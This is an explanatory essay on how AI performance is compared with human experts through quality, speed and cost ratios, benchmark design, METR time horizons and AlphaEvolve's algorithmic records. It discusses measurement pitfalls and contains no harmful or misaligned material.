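# How far AI can exceed human experts: performance ratios in design, engineering, manufacturing and military tasks

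## What does it mean for an AI to be ten times better than an expert?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that takes people years of training, such as writing software, laying out computer chips and designing mechanical parts. Researchers compare an AI system with a skilled person by giving both the same task and measuring the results. They often express the comparison as a capability multiplier, or performance ratio, which is the AI's result divided by the human expert's. A multiplier of 1 means the two performed equally well, and a multiplier below 1 means the expert did better. When a lower figure is better, as with running time or cost, the expert's result is divided by the AI's instead.

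Most of the systems in these comparisons contain a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose and computer code. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other and sometimes with people.

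A multiplier is incomplete without a measure and an expert baseline, which is the human result that the AI's result is divided by. A quality ratio describes how much better the AI's result is, a speed ratio how much sooner it arrives, and a cost ratio how much less it costs. Some studies report how often each side succeeds, or how often a judge prefers one side's work, and these rates need more care to convert into a ratio.

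The same running times can give different performance ratios. Suppose a program runs in 100 seconds, an expert rewrites it to run in 50, and an AI rewrites the original to run in 25. The AI's program is 2 times as fast as the expert's, but the AI saved only 1.5 times as many seconds (75 against 50). If the AI's version ran in 5 seconds, it would be ten times as fast as the expert's, but the AI would have saved only 1.9 times as many seconds (95 against 50). The ratio of seconds saved could never reach 2, because there were only 100 seconds to save. Both are quality ratios, since they describe the finished program. A speed ratio would instead compare how long the rewriting took, such as a week for the expert and an hour for the AI.

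### One system, several ratios

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks, shows how much the measures can differ for a single system. Models and human experts proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them all out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 (a processor for AI work) and 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the baseline.

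The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, finished with a score 1.14 times the expert's. It needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score, which gives a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. And it cost $282 a run against $9,123 for the experts, about 32 times less. Someone could truthfully call this system 14% better than an expert, or 2.3 times better, or 32 times better. (The last figure also has a slightly different denominator. It uses the average cost of all the experts' runs, while the scores are set against the best run on each task.)

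The first two numbers differ because progress gets harder as a run goes on. If doubling the computing time improves an expert's score by only a tenth, a model that scores a tenth better is worth a doubling of computing time. Both numbers are valid, but they also show different trends. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, a sharp acceleration. The final scores of the same models doubled about every 14.6 months over the period from 2023, with no significant change of pace.

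Speed and cost ratios get very large when nobody checks the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked other professionals to compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, finished 90 times as fast as the professionals and at 1/474 of the cost, but its work was usually worse, winning only 39% of the comparisons.

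The study then worked out what happens if a professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the job over when the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time for review, w the model's win rate and H the time that a person needs to do the task. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. The model's own time was under 5 minutes, so the total comes to about 360 minutes and the speed ratio falls from 90 to 1.12. The cost ratio falls from 474 to 1.18. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, was 327 times as fast as a person by the simple measure and *slower* than a person working alone (0.87) once review and repair counted. Newer models win more often, but the formula has a ceiling that better models do not move: with a win rate of 100% and the same 109 minutes of review, the ratio would still be only about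 3.6. The estimate is rough in both directions, since it charges nothing for reviewing the human's work and nothing extra for a disastrous mistake.

A win rate measures how often one side did better but not by how much, so it isn't a multiplier. A model that wins every comparison narrowly gets the same 100% as one that wins every comparison by a wide margin. Judges also disagree with each other, and in GDPval two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

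Comparing success rates can also mislead. If an expert completes a task correctly 90% of the time and an AI 99% of the time, the AI succeeds 1.1 times as often and fails a tenth as often. Which ratio matters depends on how serious a failure is. For work where reliability is essential, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes counting "nines" instead: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten.

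A large multiplier can also come with no gain in skill. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave AI researchers a thought experiment that replaces each employee of an AI company with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The copies supply 900 times the mental labour, but the scenario assumes each has the same skills as the person it replaced.

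### Which expert, and on what terms?

The choice of baseline can change a ratio as much as the choice of measure. In the running example, the AI's program took 25 seconds, which is 3.6 times as fast as a hurried colleague's 90-second version. If the best published program already runs in 26 seconds, the AI's program is only 1.04 times as fast, and most people would call that a tie. A ratio measured against tuned expert work is therefore a different finding from the same ratio measured against a convenient default.

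TasteVal sets a fairly high human baseline. It hired 24 people with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could not use AI to design their experiments. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can build and improve other AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant running Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they were compared with. The agent trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. That result measures what a person adds to the model, not the ratio of AI to unaided expert performance. Some older baselines have the same problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people who set the baseline for one group of AI research tasks also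 had AI tools, and the paper warns that their scores may be too high for that reason.

Weak effort by the human participants also inflates the AI's ratio, and a person who earns a flat fee for a dull test may not try very hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers who publish a human baseline to state at least how much time the participants had and what resources they could use.

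Whether an AI outperforms people can depend on the time limit. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents and people try to reproduce published AI research, OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours. It wrote a lot of code quickly, then mostly stopped improving after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and passed the model after 24 hours. The model's multiplier over people would therefore have fallen from above 1 in the early hours to below 1 after a day and a half.

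Money is a fairer unit of comparison than hours because an agent can run many copies at once and a person cannot. METR's scheme starts from two curves that show the scores the agent and the human reach at each level of spending. The vertical gap between the curves compares quality at equal spending, and the horizontal gap compares spending at equal quality. If a person needs $5,000 to reach a given score and an agent needs $500, the cost ratio at that score is 10. The ratio may differ at other scores because the curves may have different shapes.

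An AI agent may outperform a human at small budgets but fall behind at large ones. METR (2026) calls the budget at which the two perform equally the agent's expenditure horizon. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least possible time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Compared with that estimate, the agents' horizons in preliminary runs ranged from $0 to $3,000. Above those amounts, human labour was the cheaper way to improve the program, which people had already worked on for a long time.

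A crossing point exists only while people still do better than the AI at some budget. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts for less money, so it had no well-defined horizon. The cost ratio at a fixed score can still be calculated in such cases, and it is the more useful number once an AI leads at every budget tried.

A fair comparison also requires giving the AI and the experts the same information. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models on four tasks, the models' compute multipliers fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The human experts always had the rule. They would presumably have scored lower without it too, so the reduced multipliers are a lower bound on what a fair comparison would show.

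### Scales without a true zero

The ratio of two measurements is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Zero seconds is no time, and zero dollars is no cost. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. Most test scores have the same problem, since a score of zero doesn't mean no ability.

Suppose an expert answers 40 of 100 exam questions correctly and an AI answers 80. The AI seems twice as good. If we add 100 easy questions that both get right, the scores become 140 and 180, a ratio of about 1.3, though neither one's ability has changed. The ratio can shift like this because a score of zero on the exam doesn't mean zero knowledge. Researchers can choose the zero deliberately, as TasteVal does by scoring a simple "naive" solution 0 and the expert's solution 1, but the ratio then depends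 on that choice. Suppose the naive solution has an error of 4.0, the expert's 3.0 and the model's 2.9. The model's improvement is 1.1 times the expert's. If the naive solution's error were 3.2 instead, the same two results would give a ratio of 1.5.

Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, have no zero at all. The best human player has reached about 2,840 and the best chess programs stand near 3,700. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.3, and that number means nothing: if the rating bodies added 1,000 points to every player tomorrow, every prediction of the system would stay the same and the ratio would drop to 1.22. The difference between two ratings is what carries information. For a gap of D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

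1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%. The gap of roughly 860 points between the best programs and the best human means odds of about 140 to 1, though this figure is approximate because the programs mostly play each other, not people. "Ten times better" can thus describe the odds of winning, but it does not mean that the moves are ten times as good. A slight edge on each move, kept up for forty moves, can be enough to win nearly every game.

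### Strength, effort and the limits of human judges

The word "superhuman" covers at least two questions. The first is how strong the system is, meaning whether it is better than an average person, an average expert, nearly every expert, or everyone. CheXNet, a 2017 program for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its study. It was certainly also better at this than 99% of all people, but only because fewer than 1% of people are radiologists. The second question is how much effort the system needs to get its result.

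A system can far exceed people in strength while requiring much more effort. On ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%, against about 64% for an average paid online worker. It did so by attempting every puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of around $3,000 a puzzle, which is 600 times the roughly $5 a person costs. The effort required can fall very fast. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task.

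When an AI system is far better than the people grading it, they have difficulty judging how good it is. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim gives the hypothetical example of a test devised in 1970 in which grandmasters grade chess programs' moves. The test would have worked for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Ten years later, the grades would have been worthless. A grandmaster who loses to a program cannot easily tell whether it is slightly better than he is or far better. Chess programs can be compared by having them play each other, but most work has no such contest.

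Written tests have a related limit. If an expert scores 95 out of 100, no AI can score more than about 1.05 times as much, however able it is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model of this limit, in which a question separates two systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. As systems improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and writing those questions requires the scarcest human experts. The model assumes this pattern rather than proving it, but the history of language benchmarks fits it well.

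Manheim himself gives exceptions to his argument. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof that nobody could have found, and accident counts show whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Likewise, anyone can time a program without judging how it works. His argument applies where expert opinion is the measure. In medicine, that measure can even lower an AI's ratio when the AI is right. If it finds a cancer too faint for any radiologist to see, the finding counts as a false alarm. The error is discovered only if somebody checks a year later which patients turned out to be ill.

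## Why is the ratio near one on some tasks and very large on others?

The best possible result on a task limits how far any AI system can outperform an expert. Headroom is the gap between the best human result and the best possible one, and the ratio of the two results is the largest quality ratio any system could reach. If an expert plans a delivery route of 102 kilometres and the shortest possible route is 100 kilometres, the ratio cannot exceed 1.02.

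The more work people have put into a task, the less room is left for improvement. A standard exercise in performance engineering, the craft of making programs run faster, is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. In Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, this takes 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. In C, which is compiled to machine code, it takes 1,156 seconds. Changing the order in which the program steps through the tables cuts that to 178 seconds, and turning on the compiler's optimisations cuts it to 55. Spreading the work over the processor's cores brings it down to 3 seconds. Splitting the tables into blocks and using instructions that handle several numbers at once brings it to 0.39 seconds, about 53,000 times as fast as the Python version.

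By then the program runs at 42% of the processor's peak arithmetic speed, so a perfect version would be only about 2.4 times as fast again. An AI that wrote the perfect version would have a ratio of almost 128,000 against the Python and 2.4 against the tuned program. Intel's own library for such calculations takes 0.41 seconds, which leaves a factor of 2.5. (The limit assumes the usual method of multiplying, which needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations here. A method that needed fewer could beat it.)

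Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that transistors cannot get much smaller, and that better software, algorithms and hardware architecture are now the most promising way to make computers faster. Their argument holds only if a good deal of existing code is, like the slow version, far from its limit.

For most tasks nobody knows the optimum, but mathematicians can sometimes calculate the most that a solution could fall short of it. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a tour through 1,904,711 of the world's cities. By 2007, programs had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible one, so no later system, however capable, can shorten it by more than about 0.05%. Physics sets similar limits on engines and other machines, but business strategies and research plans have no known limit of this kind.

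A task with no room for improvement in quality may still have plenty in speed or cost, because gaining the last fraction of a percent of quality in a problem like the world tour can take an enormous amount of computation.

### The same gap in ability, on easy and hard tasks

Many tasks have no score, only success or failure. There the ratio depends on how hard the task is as well as on how able the two sides are. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests, places ability and difficulty on a single scale. For a person of ability a and a task of difficulty d, the chance of success is

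1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Suppose an AI is 2 units more able than an expert, and both attempt an easy task (difficulty 4 units below the expert's ability), a medium one (equal to it) and a hard one (4 units above it).

| Task | Expert succeeds | AI succeeds | AI's successes per expert success | Expert's failures per AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
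| Easy | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.02 | 7.3 |
| Middling | 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Hard | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 | 1.1 |

The gap in ability is the same in every row. On still harder tasks the ratio of successes approaches e², or about 7.4, because the formula is almost equal to e^(a − d) when success is very unlikely, and 2 more units of ability multiply that by e². On very easy tasks the ratio of failures approaches the same limit.

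So the choice of tasks can produce a ratio of 1.02 or 6.6 with no change in the AI or the expert. On a test with one task of each kind, the expert would average 50% and the AI 67%, a ratio of 1.3. Developers tend to replace a benchmark once AI systems pass nearly all of it, which shifts the comparison towards hard tasks and, if the model holds, raises the ratio of successes.

The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and machines, which is only roughly true. Tasks that take human experts a similar amount of time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

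*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI, using 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for AI hardly rose. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily. An AI that moves from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although task length increases tenfold in both cases.

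### Long chains of steps

A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in success rate when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an expert gets each step right 99% of the time and an AI 99.9% of the time, then over 10 steps the expert finishes without a mistake in 90% of attempts and the AI in 99%, a ratio of 1.1. Over 100 steps, the expert succeeds in 37% of attempts and the AI in 90%, a ratio of about 2.5. Over 1,000 steps, the expert succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the AI in 37% of attempts, a ratio of about 8,500.

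Real projects seldom work like that, because people notice and fix mistakes. An expert who errs on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of those errors in time does as well as the AI in the example, and the ratio falls to 1. Very large ratios of this kind should therefore appear only where errors are both fatal and hard to notice. A performance ratio calculated from single steps is also a poor guide to performance on a long task unless somebody has measured how often the expert and the AI each recover from their errors.

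Advantages can multiply in a similar way when a result depends on several factors. Gwern suggests that scientific output may be the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there were five such factors, a researcher who was 20% better on each would produce about 2.5 times as much. In chess, small advantages accumulate over the moves of a game, and again over the games of a match. A player who wins 94% of single games will win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches, so odds of 16 to 1 in a game become roughly 500 to 1 in a match.

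### What more attempts and more computing power can buy

An AI system can try a problem thousands of times, but how much this raises the ratio depends on how the attempts vary in quality. Suppose their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. The best of 100 attempts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 125 points. The best of a million will be about 4.9 above it, at 149. Making ten thousand times as many attempts improves the best result by less than a fifth. If an occasional attempt is far better than the rest, extra attempts help more.

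Repetition helps much more when an attempt either works or doesn't. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make it almost certain. Somebody still has to recognise the attempt that worked. The attempts must also be independent, or later ones will fail for the same reason as the first. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, and GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks.

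More computing power can also make very little difference. On some problems, the work doubles each time the problem grows by one unit, such as one more stop on a route. A machine with 1,000 times the computing power can handle only about 10 more stops, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. If the expert's machine could manage 50 stops, the AI's could manage about 60, a ratio of 1.2. On other problems, the work grows more slowly. For example, the work of multiplying tables of numbers by the usual method grows with the cube of their size, so 1,000 times the computing power can handle tables with 10 times as many rows and columns.

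Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and others have used the steep cases to argue that AI cannot get far ahead of people. In Gwern's summary, they reason that most problems that matter are steep, so even the best system will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. They expect the rewards to be only slightly larger too, which would make little difference over time.

Gwern rejects every step of this argument. The mathematical results usually apply to methods that must give the exact answer even in the worst case, which practical work rarely requires. Programs have found the exact shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps are much easier than the worst possible ones, and a nearly shortest tour is usually good enough. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot can find its way even though it may navigate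 less well than a person.

The theory also leaves out constant factors, which are differences in speed that do not depend on the size of the problem. The tuned program is 53,000 times as fast as the Python one, though both perform the same multiplication and their work grows at the same rate. On a problem whose work doubles with each added stop, that speedup would allow only about 16 more stops in the same time. The critics have a point about such problems, unless the system finds a shortcut of the kind Gwern describes.

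I think Gwern's reply about rewards is the stronger part. If a shipping company keeps 4% of its revenue as profit, and slightly better routes save it 2% of revenue, its profit rises by half. Similarly, an investor who earns an extra 1% every year ends up far ahead of the others. These examples refute the claim that a small technical lead must have small consequences, but the lead itself is still small, with a quality ratio of about 1.02 for the routes.

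### Hard to do and hard to check

AI systems are much further ahead on tasks that are easy to check, even those that can take years, than on tasks that are hard to check. A team may need a long time to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, but a computer can compare the two programs' outputs in minutes. Choosing a research topic may take an afternoon, and years can pass before anyone knows whether it was a good choice. Much of the evidence for this difference comes from METR's time horizons.

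To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task, though for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, the same shape as in the Rasch model, to the agent's success rate at each length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

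A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage, using the time people need as the unit of difficulty. It is not a performance ratio, so doubling the horizon doesn't make an agent twice as good as an expert. It also isn't the time the agent spends working, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are ones a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would often be quicker.

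The time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, about a fourteenth as long. It corrected a curve-fitting mistake the following month, which changed its estimates. Since May it has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

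The choice of tasks also affects the numbers. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new software for running them, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The trend is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

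METR's tasks are all scored automatically, but an agent often can't run the scoring while it works. It may get much further on tasks where it can easily check its own progress, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). For models that were public on 1 March 2026, he estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had previously expected about 4 times. For the end of 2026, he forecast years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

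His explanation is that the agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and start again. A mistake then delays the project rather than ruining it, so errors no longer compound as they do in a chain of 1,000 unchecked steps. Easy checking also helps with training. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, and this is simplest when a program can check whether the model succeeded.

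Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He also gave them an AI research task that was easy to check but had a starting point people had already optimised. On that task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress by the standard of a strong professional. The agents mostly made small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas, so easy checking didn't help much when there was little left to gain without a new idea. He does not identify the projects, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, so these figures are all one experienced person's estimates.

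A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, doubted that the horizons were so long, arguing that such projects divide easily into parts and that the longest part an agent must handle as a whole may take a person only a few days or a week. METR's definition supports this objection. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them at once. The objection matters less to someone who only wants the software.

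AI has progressed much less on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

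Ease of checking may not fully explain why the ratio varies between tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the possibility that people call a task "unverifiable" partly because current models are bad at it. If so, the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks could move as models improve, even if people check the work in the same way.

Everyday work at AI companies seems harder for AI than the benchmarks are. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predict. Greenblatt also thinks that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks, but only by a factor of 2 or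 3. In the spring, he saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly.

Outside software, the length of a task may matter much less. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of job tasks, and kept to those where a language model could plausibly save time. They had 41 models answer, and people with experience of each job graded the answers. About 60% of the answers were usable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

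When a task took a person ten times as long, a model's chance of producing a usable answer fell by only about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60%. The curve for METR's tasks is four times as steep, which would take 60% down to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues offer a possible reason, assuming that a task fails at the first fatal mistake. Success would then fall quickly with length if longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on each other, and slowly if they mostly contain more of the same kind of work. Among the kinds of work studied, architecture and engineering had one of the steepest curves, while length made no clear difference in legal work.

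The design of the study probably made the curve flatter too. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models were told to answer in no more than 700 words. Ten-hour jobs often take that long because someone has to find documents, use several programs or talk to colleagues, and the study left most of that out.

Its results also show how the same improvement can look slow or very fast, depending on how it is measured. Among the leading models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the horizon, or the length of task they could do at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, which is about a 22-fold increase per year. On tasks of a fixed length, their success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and their failure rate would take more than two years to halve. When success hardly depends on length, a slight improvement moves the horizon a long way,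 so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

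## How much have AI systems improved on algorithms devised by people?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list or finding a short delivery route. Computers can usually test algorithms quickly, and AI systems do best on work that is easy to check. But people have been improving the famous algorithms for decades, so there may be little left to gain. The best-documented AI improvements to these range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent. In contests on newly written problems, where people have only hours to work, AI systems narrowly lost in 2025 and easily won in 2026.

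DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with systems that were each built for one kind of algorithm. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply tables of numbers, and AlphaDev (2023) searched for faster ways to sort short lists. Ernest Davis writes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because it could not extend the system to other problems. DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system of the same name, which can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can test and score.

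### Evolutionary search with a language model

AlphaEvolve improves programs by a method modelled on natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that tests and scores proposed solutions. The starting program can be crude. For a delivery problem, it might always send the van to the nearest remaining stop, and the evaluator might add up the kilometres driven on a hundred sample maps.

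AlphaEvolve stores the starting program in a database, then repeats a cycle. It writes a prompt that includes some of the better programs so far, and language models from Google's Gemini family generate changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, the evaluator scores it, and the correct programs with the highest scores go into the database for possible use in later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the measure of the programs' fitness.

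A search that kept only the best program would tend to get stuck making ever smaller changes to one idea when a different idea would work better. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. An island model keeps several populations of programs, which develop separately for most of the search. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program with a middling score can be kept alongside a long one with a high score.

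Random changes to code usually break it, whereas a language model's changes often make sense. Better models also seem to need fewer tries. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, generated millions of programs in a search, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls this a remarkable improvement and would like to know how DeepMind achieved it.

### Saving one multiplication in 49

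Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It reports that the system rediscovered the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Davis takes the 75% to include the 20%, which would mean that AlphaEvolve fell short on about 25% of the problems. If the two groups are separate, it fell short on about 5%.

The most famous result is in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method takes 8 multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 but needs more additions. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so two rounds of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, where the usual method takes 64. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only for binary arithmetic, in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for complex numbers, which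 can include the square root of −1. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 mutations.

AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications where Strassen's uses 49, a saving of about 2%. The saving compounds, because a programmer can divide a large matrix into a 4-by-4 arrangement of blocks, divide each block the same way, and so on, saving 2% at every level. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has six such levels, since 4^6 = 4,096. Over all six levels, the usual method takes 64^6 (68.7 billion) multiplications, Strassen's takes 49^6 (13.8 billion) and AlphaEvolve's takes 48^6 (12.2 billion). Strassen's method cut the number of multiplications by a factor of 5, and AlphaEvolve's cut it by a further factor of 1.13.

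Davis doubted that the method had any practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so using the method on ordinary numbers would take between 50 and 144 of them, more than Strassen's 49. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They transformed AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that still takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 one, which had reduced the count from 66 to 63.

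Someone had reportedly already announced a similar result using 48 multiplications. If that result is sound, AlphaEvolve only tied the record for complex numbers. But the earlier method requires complex numbers, according to a follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), so AlphaEvolve's is still the more useful of the two.

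The practical gain is smaller than the count of multiplications suggests, because additions take time too. Strassen's method takes about 7n^2.807 operations in total for an n-by-n matrix. The follow-up gives about 8.19n^2.792 for a version of the 48-multiplication method, which is fewer only for matrices with more than roughly 40,000 rows. Converting the matrices to another form first lowers the 8.19 to 7, but the same technique also helps Strassen's method. Algorithms with much lower exponents have long existed in theory. Davis points out that the best known algorithm grows as n^2.37, but it is completely impractical.

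### How much are the other records worth?

AlphaEvolve also set a record for the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the number is unknown, but the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593, a quality ratio of 1.0017. Mathematicians have proved that the number cannot exceed 868, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.47. AlphaEvolve closed 0.36% of the gap between the old record and that limit.

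Davis suspects that the human work behind the old record is more valuable than the new record. One of the papers that reached 592 is a general study of geometric symmetries, in which the 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of 26 pages. Other mathematicians can reuse an idea like that, whereas AlphaEvolve's arrangement seems more arbitrary to him. He admits that he is not a mathematician and that people in the field have sometimes been excited by much smaller gains.

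*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that researchers have since used AlphaEvolve in more theoretical work, establishing new results on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to problems such as the shortest tour through a set of cities. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says it is valuable for quickly finding counterexamples to a conjecture, which improves his intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find. A performance ratio calculated from the final records would miss most of this benefit.

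Davis also saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. A year later, Google DeepMind reported 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. It also reported delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than a logistics company's "heavily optimized" ones. These examples weaken Davis's objection, but Google DeepMind chose which successes to report, and did not say in its announcement who had tuned the earlier solutions or for how long. Davis was more impressed from the start by Google's uses of AlphaEvolve in its own data centres, AI training and chip design.

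His complaint about missing information is harder to dismiss. By June 2025, DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, not those of the 37 or more on which it didn't. He asked how much human time, computing power and trial and error went into the successes and the failures. Google DeepMind had said that it could set up most experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, found that experts worked hard for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because finding the right evaluator may take much longer than writing a first one. Running time alone is therefore not enough to calculate a speed ratio.

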